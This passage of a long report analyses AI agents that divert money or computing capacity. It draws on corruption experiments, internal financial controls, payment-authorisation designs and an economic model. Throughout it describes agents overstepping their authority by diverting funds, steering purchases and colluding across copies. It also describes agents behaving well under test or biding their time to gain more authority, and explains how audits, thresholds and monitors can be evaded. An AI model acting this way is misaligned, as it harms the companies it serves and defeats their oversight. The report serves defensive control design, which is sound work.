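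About 27.7 per cent of the spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, and 19.2 per cent in villages that expected one. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, since Olken's estimates ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points depending on the method and the spending covered. The audits still appear to have been worth their price, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

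Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but mostly procedural faults such as missing receipts or badly run tenders. These were rarely proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. Audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, which suggests that officials worried more about losing votes than about being prosecuted.

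Villages hid most of the theft by claiming to have used more materials and labour than they had, which is hard to check. They reported prices accurately, since anyone can look up the price of gravel. Audits also seem to have changed the form favouritism took. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and the auditors did not check for family ties. Olken regards this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, which would mean the audits reduced diversion partly by pushing officials towards steering. However, the relatives may simply have been more reliable workers.

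Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to monitor the projects by inviting hundreds of them to meetings about the spending. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total losses hardly changed. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) re-examined the experiment and found that villagers' participation had a large effect where there was no audit, but no effect where there was one. The paper argues that people put less effort into monitoring when they expect a credible authority to do it. If a company adds an automated check to its purchasing system, its staff might similarly stop checking purchases themselves.

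### A call centre that changed its rate of checking

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor tested how employees respond to being checked. Their experiment involved 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. A caller could cheat by reporting a pledge no one had made. The researchers varied how often the company appeared to check.

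Some callers cheated much more when checks became rarer, but many did not change their behaviour. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues field experiments, reports that the change in the ratio of bad calls to good ones differed between the two groups by an estimated 78 per cent. Those who cheated more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring.

Olken notes that the call-centre study also found diminishing returns to more frequent checks. He suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the Indonesian villages might have achieved most of the benefit at much lower cost.

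Monitoring one kind of behaviour may not improve another. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored the quality of their work. Quality improved only when penalties for mistakes were harsh, and the students became less punctual. Monitoring had no effect on theft, and about 10 per cent of participants stole.

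### How AI agents differ from human delegates

Olken's audits probably reduced theft mainly because people feared being caught, since he found no clear difference between villages audited during construction and those audited only afterwards. An AI agent has no salary, career or election to lose, and no fear of prison. An agent that wants a bigger budget next year still has a reason to avoid getting caught, because the company could replace or retrain it. An agent whose goals end with the current task has no such reason, so an audit will reduce its misuse only if somebody finds the problem and corrects it. Olken's auditors seldom found proof, so the 8-point fall in missing money is a poor guide to what audits would achieve with that kind of agent.

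Bonding also works differently for an AI system, because the system has nothing of its own to forfeit. Its developer could instead promise to compensate customers for money the system diverts. That would give the developer a reason to look for such diversions, though it would not change the system's own incentives.

AI agents can leave much fuller records than people do. A company can keep every message an agent reads and every command it runs, while a purchasing manager's reasons mostly stay in his head. But the Indonesian villages had accounts too, and Olken found the missing gravel by digging up the roads. In Uganda, the researchers found the missing grants by comparing records kept by people with different interests. The lesson that records should be checked against a separate source applies to AI agents with little change, because it doesn't depend on the delegate's motives. ROME's developers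 found the mining in much the same way, by matching the firewall's alerts to the agent's activity records.

Companies that use AI agents may lose some of the warnings they get about human fraudsters. In ACFE's cases, 39 per cent of perpetrators were living beyond their means, which an AI agent cannot do. Employees' tips exposed about 24 per cent of the frauds, and such tips may become rarer if agents replace the colleagues who would have noticed.

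A simple model can roughly estimate the effect of losing employees' tips. If a fraud has the same chance of discovery every month and the median duration is 12 months, investigators would find 29 per cent of frauds within six months, and 3 per cent would last more than five years. These figures are fairly close to ACFE's 33 and 5 per cent. Without employees' tips, the median duration in this model would rise to about 16 months. Better automated monitoring could make up for the lost tips, but at present it exposes few frauds.

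Testing before hiring should be a large advantage of AI. Employers ran background checks on 64 per cent of the perpetrators in ACFE's cases, and 88 per cent of those checks found nothing wrong. A company can test an AI agent on thousands of invented purchases before giving it any money. If the agent diverted funds in one purchase in 1,000, a test of 3,000 purchases would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one diversion. But this works only if the agent behaves the same in tests as at work. Some of the callers behaved better when they expected checks, and a misaligned AI that could recognise a test might do the same.

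The call centre's varied staff partly protected it, since many callers stayed honest when checks fell. Copies of one AI model offer less of this protection. Suppose one person in five would cheat if unchecked. A company with 1,000 employees can expect about 200 cheats. If one AI model in five would cheat and the company runs 1,000 copies of a single model, it has an 80 per cent chance of no cheats and a 20 per cent chance of 1,000. The expected number is still 200, but the company now has a one in five chance of five times that many. Copies may behave differently when they have different instructions, so real cases would be less extreme.

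The findings about authority and collusion probably carry over to AI agents, because they depend largely on what delegates can access and whose checks they can get round. An agent with an executive's permissions could do as much damage as an executive, and copies of an agent could collude by approving one another's payments. Diversion should also still shift to wherever nobody is checking, if the agent can work out where that is. This may be easier for an agent than for a person, since its instructions may include the company's purchasing policy.

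Copies also share the risk of discovery. Suppose copies of one model are each diverting $9,400 a month at 100 companies. With the same monthly chance of discovery as human frauds, the median wait until the first company noticed would be 12 months divided by 100, or less than four days. In practice it would take longer, because a few days of small thefts leave little to find. If the first discovery stopped all the copies, the median total loss in this example would be about $113,000, roughly the same as from one typical human fraud. If the company fixed its own agent and told nobody, and every other company did the same, the total would be about $16 million. (That figure depends on the average duration, which in this model is about 17 months because a few frauds go on for years.)

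## Financial controls applied to AI agents

Organisations protect money from their own staff with routine checks called internal controls. A company can apply the same checks to an AI agent, but each check depends on assumptions about the person who handles the money, and some of those assumptions are false for software.

### A payment from authority to audit

Before a factory buys a $48,000 pump, it must decide who may buy pumps. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which sets the rules for US federal agencies, describes authorisation as the principal means of ensuring that only valid transactions begin. An organisation can tie authority to a person's login, so that the purchasing system rejects orders from anyone without permission. This control assumes that each login belongs to one person and that the person understands what their job covers.

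An employee's purchasing authority usually comes with a spending limit, such as $50,000 per order. This limit relies on the employee placing few enough orders that colleagues would notice an unusual number.

The factory also divides the work among employees, a control called segregation of duties. An engineer requests the pump, a buyer orders it, a storekeeper receives it and an accounts clerk pays for it. A dishonest buyer would need an accomplice, who might refuse or report him. GAO accepts that this control cannot stop employees who collude.

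Before paying for a pump, a factory's clerk checks that the factory ordered one pump, received one pump and was billed for one pump at the agreed price. Unique order and invoice numbers make it harder to pay the same bill twice. Comparing the order, delivery record and invoice is a reliable check only if different people write them, because someone who could write all three could make them agree.

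A large or unusual payment may need a second approval, from a higher level or another department. The second approval helps only if both approvers check the payment and the second might notice something the first missed.

After the bank pays, somebody reconciles the factory's ledger with the bank statement, and an auditor may later examine the purchase. These checks find a loss only after it has happened. They rely on the factory being able to bear the loss or recover the money, and on the risk of being caught deterring people, as it seems to have done in Olken's villages.

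A 2024 draft of GAO's standards lists three conditions often present when people commit fraud: a motive, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets them justify it. An employer can influence all three, for example through pay, supervision and hiring. With an AI agent, the finance department can still reduce the opportunity, but whatever corresponds to motive and attitude depends mostly on how the developer trained the model, which the finance department cannot inspect.

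### Payment limits and running totals

Suppose an AI agent may approve payments of up to $10,000, and larger ones go to a manager. Ten payments of $9,500 to one supplier in the same month all pass, although they add up to $95,000. If the company also limits the agent to $50,000 per supplier per month, the first five payments go through, for a total of $47,500. The payment system blocks the sixth because it would bring the total to $57,000.

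The effect of a cumulative limit depends on which payments the company adds together. A $50,000 limit per supplier would not stop an agent from sending $9,500 to each of ten suppliers. A limit on the agent's total spending would cover all ten payments, but it has to leave room for legitimate purchases. If the agent normally spends $400,000 a month and its limit is $500,000, it could send the extra $95,000 without exceeding the limit.

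The total should also include payments that the agent has sent but the bank has not yet settled, just as the market access rule makes brokers count unfilled orders.

### What random checks catch

Suppose a company checks a random 5 per cent of payments, and 20 payments are improper. Each improper payment has a 95 per cent chance of going unchecked, so the chance that all 20 go unchecked is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The company therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one, assuming that payments are selected independently and the reviewer always recognises an improper payment.

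| Improper payments | Share checked | Reviewer recognises an improper payment | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Always | 64% |
| 20 | 5% | Half the time | 40% |
| 20 | 14% | Always | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | Always | 5% |

If the reviewer did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, the first figure would fall to about 13 per cent.

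The last row shows why a random sample needs a payment limit. If an agent moved $190,000 in one payment, the sample would probably not include it, but the $10,000 limit would send it to a manager. To stay under the limit, the agent would have to split the money into 20 payments of $9,500, any of which could be sampled.

On average, the sample would contain only one of the 20 improper payments. If the company treats it as an isolated mistake and corrects only that one, it will miss the other 19 and lose $180,500.

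### Sarbanes-Oxley and COSO

US public companies must by law maintain controls over their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify the company's financial statements. Section 404(a) also requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, according to GAO. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls, though smaller companies and some newly listed ones are exempt. An executive who wilfully certifies false statements faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to the compliance guide *SOX Compliance Requirements for Public Companies*.

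These duties fall on people, so a company cannot avoid them by giving the work to an AI agent. Executives still need evidence that the controls worked. An auditor can ask a human approver why she signed, but to examine an AI agent's approval, the auditor needs the agent's instructions, the version of the model and the data it received. The company may have changed all three since the approval.

The act also protects investors against misleading accounts, which is a narrower aim than stopping misuse of money. A diversion of $600,000 might be too small to matter to investors in a large company, and the accounts can still be accurate if an agent steers purchases to a favoured supplier.

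The SEC has proposed changes that could exempt more companies from needing an outside auditor's opinion on their financial controls, according to KPMG's *The 404(a) opportunity*. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that a reassessment of section 404(b), which requires that opinion, was overdue, and argued that the aim should be to protect investors better by focusing on accurate reporting. If the SEC adopts its proposal, some companies could give AI agents more financial work just as they lose an independent check on their controls.

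The SEC has no detailed rules for AI in financial reporting. In June 2026 Michal Dusza, one of its deputy chief accountants, said the technology was changing too fast for prescriptive rules, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff eye AI reminders not prescriptive rules for financial reporting*. For now, companies have to rely on existing frameworks, such as those from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of five accounting and finance associations. Companies usually base the assessments that Sarbanes-Oxley requires on COSO's 2013 framework.

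COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), published in February, gives advice on applying COSO's internal control framework to AI. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes this kind of guidance from the framework itself, which is authoritative.

COSO recommends treating an AI system's output as a claim that needs evidence. One of its examples is an agent that matches transactions and records them in the accounts. The agent may record a match automatically only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the transaction breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then checks a sample of the results. The people who configure the system should not review its output.

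The guidance also distinguishes between using AI and relying on it. If an AI system matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves them after seeing only its output, the company is relying on the system and should keep records of the instructions, settings and model version. If the manager repeats the matching herself, even for a sample, the company is not relying on the system and may need less evidence.

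COSO's section on fraud covers people who exploit AI, for example with fake records or prompts that manipulate a model. It does not cover a model that pursues its own goals. Many of the same controls would still apply, but a company that followed the guidance might test its agent only for mistakes and for manipulation by outsiders.

### What changes when the delegate is software

A clerk who takes five minutes to enter a payment can make about 96 in an eight-hour day. If each is for $9,500, she can send at most $912,000 before the next morning's reconciliation. An agent that sent 1,000 such payments overnight would move $9.5 million. Daily reconciliation that is adequate for the clerk can therefore be far too slow for the agent, unless a cumulative limit stops the agent first.

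High volume also makes human review expensive, but software can compare every order with its delivery record and invoice. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable because they are less prone to human error. Its standards allow software to approve low-risk transactions automatically if people review the ones it flags. High volume most weakens the controls that need judgement.

Companies often give several programs the same login. If ten agents share one, the records show a single user, and an investigator cannot tell which agent changed a supplier's bank details and which one paid. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, even if the copies are otherwise identical, and logging the messages agents send one another. With separate identities, a company can enforce a rule that no agent may approve a payment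 it requested.

Requiring two AI agents to approve a payment may add little protection if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. If they run on the same model and miss exactly the same payments, 10 per cent get through, and the second approval adds nothing. Two copies of a model would probably fall between these cases, since they can have different instructions and information. In Anthropic's AI-run shop, the AI manager had the same blind spots as the shopkeeper it supervised.

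COSO suggests comparing outputs across independent models or against fixed calculations. Fixed calculations are more convincing where they are possible. A program that checks an account number against the supplier file cannot make the same misjudgement as a language model, though it will approve a payment to an accomplice who is already in the file.

### Letting the model propose and other software decide

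A company can write its spending rules into an agent's instructions, but the agent may misread them, ignore them or follow someone else's. Gong and colleagues propose a design in which the model has no power to pay:

1. The model writes a structured proposal that states the recipient, the amount, the purpose and the method of payment.
2. A separate program checks the proposal against the agent's authority, its limits, the current policy and any human approvals it needs.
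3. If the proposal passes, the program issues a digital token that is valid for that exact payment, once, and for a short time.
4. The payment system checks the token before it sends any money.

The token authorises a payment only to a set payee for a set amount, whereas an agent with the bank account's password can generally choose both. If anyone changes the recipient's account between the second and fourth steps, the token no longer matches the payment details and the payment fails.

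Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 36 simulated attacks, nine types in each of four areas of finance. An agent with direct access to payments let all 36 through. A second version checked the rules in the same software that ran the agent. It stopped attacks involving excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired authority or missing approvals, but let the other 20 through. In those, the attacker used an outdated policy, slipped in new instructions, changed the recipient or the payment method after the check, or used an approval twice. A third version, with separate authorisation, stopped all 36. All three versions accepted the eight legitimate transactions.

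The prototype also handled four cases in which the payment went through but the service never arrived. The version with separate authorisation kept these transactions open for someone to resolve, while the other two marked them as complete.

The test used no live language model, and the researchers designed both the attacks and the defences. A perfect score was therefore expected if the mechanism worked, and it does not predict how the design would perform in a real company. The test also left out stolen keys, collusion and a compromised control program. The program will enforce a rule even if it is wrong, and anyone who can change the rules can authorise any payment, so a company needs to guard the rules at least as carefully as its bank passwords.

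### One budget and many sub-agents

An agent may start other agents. If an agent with a $50,000 budget copies its permissions to each of ten sub-agents, they could spend $500,000 between them. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that an agent may also depend on outside models, data providers and payment services. The company using the agent then has to establish that every significant step stayed within the authority it gave, which is harder than checking one agent's permissions.

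In Muruaga's design, a sub-agent receives only the permissions that its parent already has and that its own role requires, so authority cannot grow as agents delegate it. Limits on computing costs, irreversible actions and further delegation cannot rise either. Software outside the model enforces these rules and can forbid combinations of actions. A company might, for example, apply segregation of duties to a single agent by letting it add suppliers or pay them, but not both in one session.

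Muruaga inserted harmful actions directly after an agent's first legitimate one, so that the test of the design did not depend on whether a model could be fooled. In one set of tasks, the controls cut the success rate of attempts to leak data to zero, from between 75 and 100 per cent depending on the type of work. Of the attacks that Muruaga classes as manipulation, 12.1 per cent still succeeded, down from 90.5 per cent. The controls also reduced performance on legitimate tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The design assumes that an attacker cannot operate across sessions, so an agent that added a supplier in one session and paid it in the next might get round the rule.

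Even if sub-agents' budgets add up correctly at the start, lost messages can cause overspending. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how this can happen. In dollars, their example might run as follows:

1. A coordinator has $20,000 and gives $10,000 each to agents A and B.
2. B spends its $10,000.
3. A sends a payment of $10,000, but the confirmation gets lost.
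4. The coordinator waits, concludes that A has failed, and takes back A's $10,000.
5. It gives that money to B, which spends it.
6. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have now spent $30,000, although nobody exceeded the budget they appeared to have. Zhu and Wang prevent this by requiring every dollar to stay in exactly one category:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

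Money in transit is moving between agents. Reserved money is set aside for a payment an agent has not yet sent, and quarantined money belongs to a payment whose outcome is unknown. Committed money has gone to the recipient. Forfeited money is permanently out of use because nobody could establish what happened to it. In the example, A's $10,000 would go into quarantine when A sent the payment, and the coordinator could not take it back just because no confirmation had arrived. B's $10,000 would be committed, so B could not spend it again.

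The rule also prevents double counting when agents combine their work. If two agents both refer a third agent to the same $10,000, the total available to the third agent is still $10,000.

Zhu and Wang prove that their protocol keeps spending within the budget under stated conditions. They also checked it with software that explores possible sequences of events, and with experiments where they crashed programs partway through. The checks detected a faulty version that refunded money after a delay, as the coordinator did in the example. The most important condition is that every payment passes through a trusted gateway, since the protocol cannot count a payment made outside it.

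Giving each sub-agent a fixed budget prevents two of them from spending the same money, but it makes budgets less flexible. Suppose a company gives ten sub-agents $10,000 each and they lose contact with one another. If one of them needs $12,000, it must wait, even if the other nine have spent nothing. The company could keep a shared reserve instead, but two agents that were out of contact might both spend it.

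### Steering within the limits

None of these controls is designed to detect a valid payment that serves the agent's own ends. The advertising system described at the start, which always chose the same one of three similar sellers and paid it $12 million a year, would pass them all. The company has approved the seller, and each order is within the budget. Different people or agents request, approve and pay for the advertising. The order, the proof that the advertisements ran and the invoice all match. A second approver sees a reasonable price, the ledger matches the bank statement, and an auditor finds complete documents. Under separate authorisation, every payment would receive a valid token, and every dollar of the budget divided among sub-agents would be accounted for.

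Random checks do no better, because no single payment to this seller is improper. The 64 per cent in the earlier example depends on a reviewer who can recognise an improper payment. Here, even checking every payment individually would find nothing.

A company could limit how much one seller receives. An even split would give each of the three sellers $4 million a year, so the system steers an extra $8 million to its favourite by giving it the whole $12 million budget. If no seller may receive more than half of the budget, the favourite gets at most $6 million, which is $2 million more than an even share. The limit would also make the company buy more from worse sellers when one seller is much better than the others.

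It could also keep a record of the offers the agent turned down. Gong and colleagues include alternatives in their structured proposals, but the model supplies them and could leave out the best one. Separate software could collect the offers directly from sellers. An auditor could then see whether the agent had repeatedly passed over cheaper offers, but would still have to judge whether it had good reasons.

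### The cost of controls and the pressure to relax them

Suppose a company's agent makes 400 payments above $10,000 each month, and a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, for a total of 100 hours. If the company raised the review threshold to $25,000, a person would review only 120 payments, saving 70 hours a month, worth $4,200 at $60 an hour. But the other 280 payments, worth about $4.5 million a month if they average $16,000, would no longer be reviewed.

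On these figures, the higher threshold saves money if reviewers would have prevented losses of less than about 0.09 per cent of that $4.5 million. After a year in which reviewers found nothing wrong, a finance director could reasonably expect smaller losses than that. Her calculation would be sound for an agent that makes occasional mistakes, but not for a misaligned one behaving well to win more authority.

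COSO warns of "threshold creep", in which a company gradually lets software handle more than it should. Each increase can look small on its own, but four rises of 25 per cent would take a $10,000 threshold to about $24,400, which a manager might have refused to approve at the outset.

Reviewers can also become less careful while the threshold stays the same, as Anthropic's testers did. COSO suggests tracking how often staff override or reverse the system's decisions. A rate near zero could mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is checking it. The company can find out which by inserting some false payments and seeing whether staff catch them.

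COSO recommends putting expiry dates on rules that suppress alerts in transaction-monitoring systems. A company could do the same with increases in payment thresholds. If each increase lapsed after six months, the stricter control would return unless somebody made the case for the increase again.

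## An economic model of AI agents that divert computing capacity

Financial controls protect individual companies, but diversion can also affect wages, prices and risks across an economy. In November 2026, Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, published a model of these effects in which companies hand computing capacity to AI agents that may divert some of it. Pinter mainly asks whether market prices can limit diversion when owners cannot control how their agents use the chips. The model is probably the most direct formal treatment of the subject so far.

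### How the agent divides its capacity

Each firm gives an AI agent computing capacity *A*. The agent puts *a* into useful work and diverts *b* to an unauthorised task, so *a* + *b* = *A*. The firm's owner then hires workers to complement the agent's useful work. The owner knows the agent's preferences but cannot change them.

The agent values two things. One is the firm's expected profit. The other is a proxy score, an apparent achievement that the owner would not pay for, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The score is

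*f*(*b*) = *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

where *ψ* is the weight the agent puts on the score and *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops being rewarding. Once the agent has diverted *b*₀, another unit adds half as much to the score as the first did.

After production, a common loss may destroy part of every firm's income. The expected share of profit that survives is *m*. If there is a 25 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of income, *m* is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.8.

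The agent keeps diverting while another unit adds more to its score than it costs in expected profit. It stops where the two are equal:

*m* × marginal profit = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*)

Marginal profit is what one more unit of useful AI work would earn the firm. The table shows the agent's choice when *A* = 1, *ψ* = 1 and *b*₀ = 0.1. The numbers are only illustrative. They are calculated with marginal profit held fixed, but in the full model it depends on what all the agents do.

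| Share of profit expected to survive (*m*) | Marginal profit | Capacity diverted (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.400 |

If marginal profit were 10 or more and *m* were 1, the agent would divert nothing despite its misaligned objective, because useful work would serve that objective better.

### Price discipline and shared risk

If agents throughout the software industry start diverting capacity, engineers get less AI help and become less productive, so firms want fewer of them. The model has a fixed number of workers, so wages fall until firms employ them all again. Lower wages and the scarcity of useful AI work make each remaining unit of that work more profitable. If marginal profit rises from 2 to 2.5, each agent diverts 0.3 instead of 0.4. Pinter calls this price discipline. Firms' total profit still falls, even though marginal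 profit rises. But this restraint doesn't require anyone to detect the diversion, unlike the earlier suggestion that rival AI systems might expose one another.

Shared risk weakens it. In the model, more diversion makes a common loss more likely, for example because agents disrupt systems that many firms use. The loss reduces profits but does not affect the agent's score, since an agent keeps the credit for passing a test today even if the firm loses income later. Greater risk therefore makes useful work less attractive relative to diversion. In the table, a fall in *m* from 1 to 0.8 raises diversion from 0.4 to 0.525. In the last row, the higher marginal profit and the higher risk cancel out exactly.

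This feedback requires the score to be safer than the profits. If a loss reduced both by the same proportion, the risk of that loss would not change the agent's choice, although diversion could still cause the loss.

### Three outcomes for one economy

Each agent's choice depends on how much diversion it expects from the others, so the same economy can have more than one outcome. In Pinter's example, which has three outcomes, the chance of a common loss is 1 − e^(−5*X*), where *X* is the share of capacity diverted.

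| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss |
|---|---|
| 3% | 14% |
| 35% | 83% |
| 87% | 99% |

If agents expect little diversion, they see profits as fairly safe and put most capacity into useful work. If they expect a lot, they divert a lot themselves, because they see little point in earning profits that will probably disappear. The middle outcome is unstable, because a small error in agents' expectations would move them further away from it.

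If *ψ* rose by about 18 per cent in this example, the low outcome would disappear, leaving only the high one. Undoing the rise might not return the economy to the low outcome, because the high outcome remains possible until *ψ* is about 27 per cent below its starting value. However, Pinter does not model how an economy would move between outcomes, and the example is extreme because the common loss destroys 99 per cent of output.

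### Whether companies install too much capacity

When a firm buys more chips, its agent diverts some of them, which makes a loss that everyone shares slightly more likely. The higher risk encourages other agents to divert more. When all firms expand together, they also bid up wages, which weakens price discipline. An individual firm has no reason to take these effects into account. Pinter shows that, with only one industry, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off, provided that agents are diverting some capacity and the outcome is stable. In one example, agents divert 34 per cent of capacity, and the best level of investment is 14 per cent below what firms choose.

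The result can reverse when there are two industries. In another example, consumers buy a product that combines software with devices. Software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents only 0.25 per cent. If device makers install more chips, they produce more devices, and software becomes scarce relative to devices. The price of software rises, so useful software work pays better and software agents divert less. Total diversion falls, so more investment in device makers' chips benefits everyone.

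Pinter varied the weight that each industry's agents put on the score, in 27 combinations. Expanding device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the benefit of the extra production outweighed the extra risk. The result is more sensitive to how quickly device agents run out of rewarding ways to divert than to these weights. If they run out much more slowly, expanding device capacity lowers welfare. Expanding it also stops raising welfare if buyers can easily substitute one good for the other.

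A tax on chips could therefore help in one industry and do harm in another. In the two-industry example, taxing both at about 10 per cent of the cost of installing another unit is worth as much as a 0.047 per cent rise in consumption, or about $24 for a household that spends $50,000 a year. The benefit seems too small and too dependent on the chosen numbers to settle whether governments should tax computing capacity.

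### Why companies might check too much

Pinter also lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad work. Verification lowers *ψ* in the model. In the first illustration, halving *ψ* to 0.5 reduces diversion from 0.4 to 0.15 if marginal profit stays at 2. But if every firm does the same, the amount of useful AI work increases greatly, firms compete for workers to work alongside the AI, and wages rise. If this lowers marginal profit to 1.6, agents divert about 0.21.

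Verification still works, but it achieves less than each owner expected when deciding how much to buy. Without shared risk, owners would buy slightly too much of it, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. With shared risk, verification also protects other firms. Owners ignore this benefit, so they may buy too much or too little.

Moving money from chips to verification has a clearer benefit. In Pinter's example, firms install about 1.2 units of capacity, of which agents divert 0.44. If all the firms buy slightly fewer chips and spend the savings on verification, the amount of useful work stays roughly the same, so diverted capacity falls by about the full amount of the cut. The risk of a common loss then falls, which encourages the agents to do a little more useful work. Firms benefit from this shift even in an industry where more chips alone would be beneficial.

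### Parameter values from AI models

Pinter had no data on how much capacity agents divert, so he asked four AI models, three times each, about a hypothetical year in an economy with 10,000 software firms. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no shared risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity, and how much income would remain after such a loss.

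The AI models' central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 6.6 per cent of capacity and that the chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent. Each set of answers gives only one possible outcome, and shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The low level of diversion comes mostly from the AI models' own answers, so it is not a finding. They also disagreed about what counts as diversion. Some of the worst cases they described were far more serious, and two of the 36 imply that a common loss is more likely than not.

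Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 estimated that agents would divert 4 to 6.5 per cent of capacity without shared risk, while Claude and GPT estimated 1 to 2 per cent. The same two models also had the highest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, but this may be a coincidence because only four models were compared. Records of how agents use real chips would be much better evidence than these guesses, as Pinter acknowledges when he suggests estimating the economic model from such data.

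### One controller for many firms

In the basic model, no agent is large enough to affect wages or the risk of a common loss. In an extension, a few controllers direct the agents of many firms, as an outside AI provider might. Each controller values the total profits and scores of the firms it serves. It has a new reason to divert, because diversion lowers the wages those firms pay and so recovers some of the lost profit. It also has a new reason not to, because diversion puts all their profits at risk. Its choice satisfies

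*ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*) = *m* × marginal profit × [1 − *ℓα* + *α*(1 − *ℓ*)*ea*/*γ*]

where *α* is the share of firms that each controller serves, *ℓ* is the share of income paid as wages, *γ* measures how much output depends on useful AI work, and *e* measures how fast *m* falls as diversion rises. The term *ℓα* is the wage effect, and the last term is the concern about shared risk.

Pinter did not apply this formula to the AI models' estimates, but it is easy to do so. In one of Claude's answers, agents divert 2 per cent of capacity without shared risk. If they diverted 10 per cent, there would be a 1 per cent chance of a common loss, which would destroy 10 per cent of income. With Pinter's other assumptions for that exercise, including a wage share of 60 per cent, the formula gives these results:

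| Who directs the agents | Capacity diverted |
|---|---|
| Many independent agents | 2% |
| Ten equal controllers | 5% |
| Three equal controllers | 13% |
| One controller | 45% |

Concentration greatly increases diversion here because the wage effect is large and the shared risk is small. The risk would have to be about 15 times as sensitive to diversion before concentration started to reduce it. The size of the increase is less certain. If *b*₀ were a tenth as large, so that diversion stopped being rewarding sooner, a single controller would divert about 14 per cent.

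A few suppliers already provide most of the AI models that large companies use. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey of 100 executives by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a stake in OpenAI. The executives expected 53 per cent of their spending on models in 2026 to go to OpenAI, and 18 per cent each to Anthropic and Google. The sum of the squared shares, the usual index of concentration, is about the same as for a market with three equal suppliers.

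Having three suppliers does not mean that only three controllers direct the agents. Each company gives its own agents instructions, and copies of a model that work for different companies cannot normally see what the others are doing. To act as one controller, the copies would have to communicate or independently arrive at the same plan, and they would have to care about the profits of other companies. The OpenAI agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages were all taking tests for the same company. The market shares show how many firms a model could reach if its copies coordinated, but they don't show that the copies do.

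Customers may also be able to switch models. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85 per cent use OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent use Anthropic, so at least about 40 per cent must use both. If one of these companies caught one model diverting its chips, it could move the work to the other fairly easily. Pinter suggests that switching could be another source of discipline but leaves it for future research. Unlike price discipline, switching would require companies to notice the diversion.

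Most companies may not yet give agents the freedom that the model assumes. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that businesses' AI use is steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. If agents did most of this work without direction, AI use would probably be spread more evenly. The weekend drop suggests that people still start most of the work, but it doesn't show how much discretion an agent has once it has a task.

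### If the agent ignores profit or plans ahead

Price discipline works only on an agent that values profit. Pinter suggests that an agent might do so because the firm's revenue may pay for its computing. With marginal profit held at 2, the agent in the first illustration would divert 0.9 of its capacity instead of 0.4 if it gave profit half as much weight, and all of its capacity at a quarter of the weight. An agent that did not value profit at all would ignore wages and prices, and only direct controls could restrain it. Price discipline also requires the agent to predict how many workers the firm will hire and at what wage, which the model assumes it does perfectly.

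The agent in the model also has no long-term plan and cannot save up its score the way an agent could save cryptocurrency of the kind ROME mined. Savings might also stay useful as they grew, while the score becomes less rewarding as it grows. Pinter finds that agents divert more when the reward declines more slowly.

A patient agent might divert less at first. Suppose its capacity starts at 1 unit and grows by half each year as long as it diverts nothing, but stays at 1 if it diverts 0.4 units a year. Over six years, steady diversion would give it 2.4 units. If it diverted nothing for five years and took everything in the sixth, it would get about 7.6. Waiting is better if the agent values a unit next year at 70 per cent or more of a unit today, ignoring the chance that somebody discovers its aims first.

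An economist who fitted Pinter's model to the first five years of that agent's records would conclude that *ψ* was close to zero, or that useful work paid too well for diversion to be worthwhile. Both conclusions would be wrong, and either might persuade the company to give the agent more chips. Market prices would not have caused the agent's good behaviour and would not prevent the diversion in year six.

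Patience has a more reassuring effect in Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. Thompson considers a misaligned AI that is too powerful for anyone to punish. It can take everything people produce, after which they produce much less, or take a share each year and leave them enough to keep working. If *S* is what it gets by taking everything at first, *s* what it gets in each later year, *T* the yearly share and *δ* the value it puts on next year relative to this year, it prefers the share when

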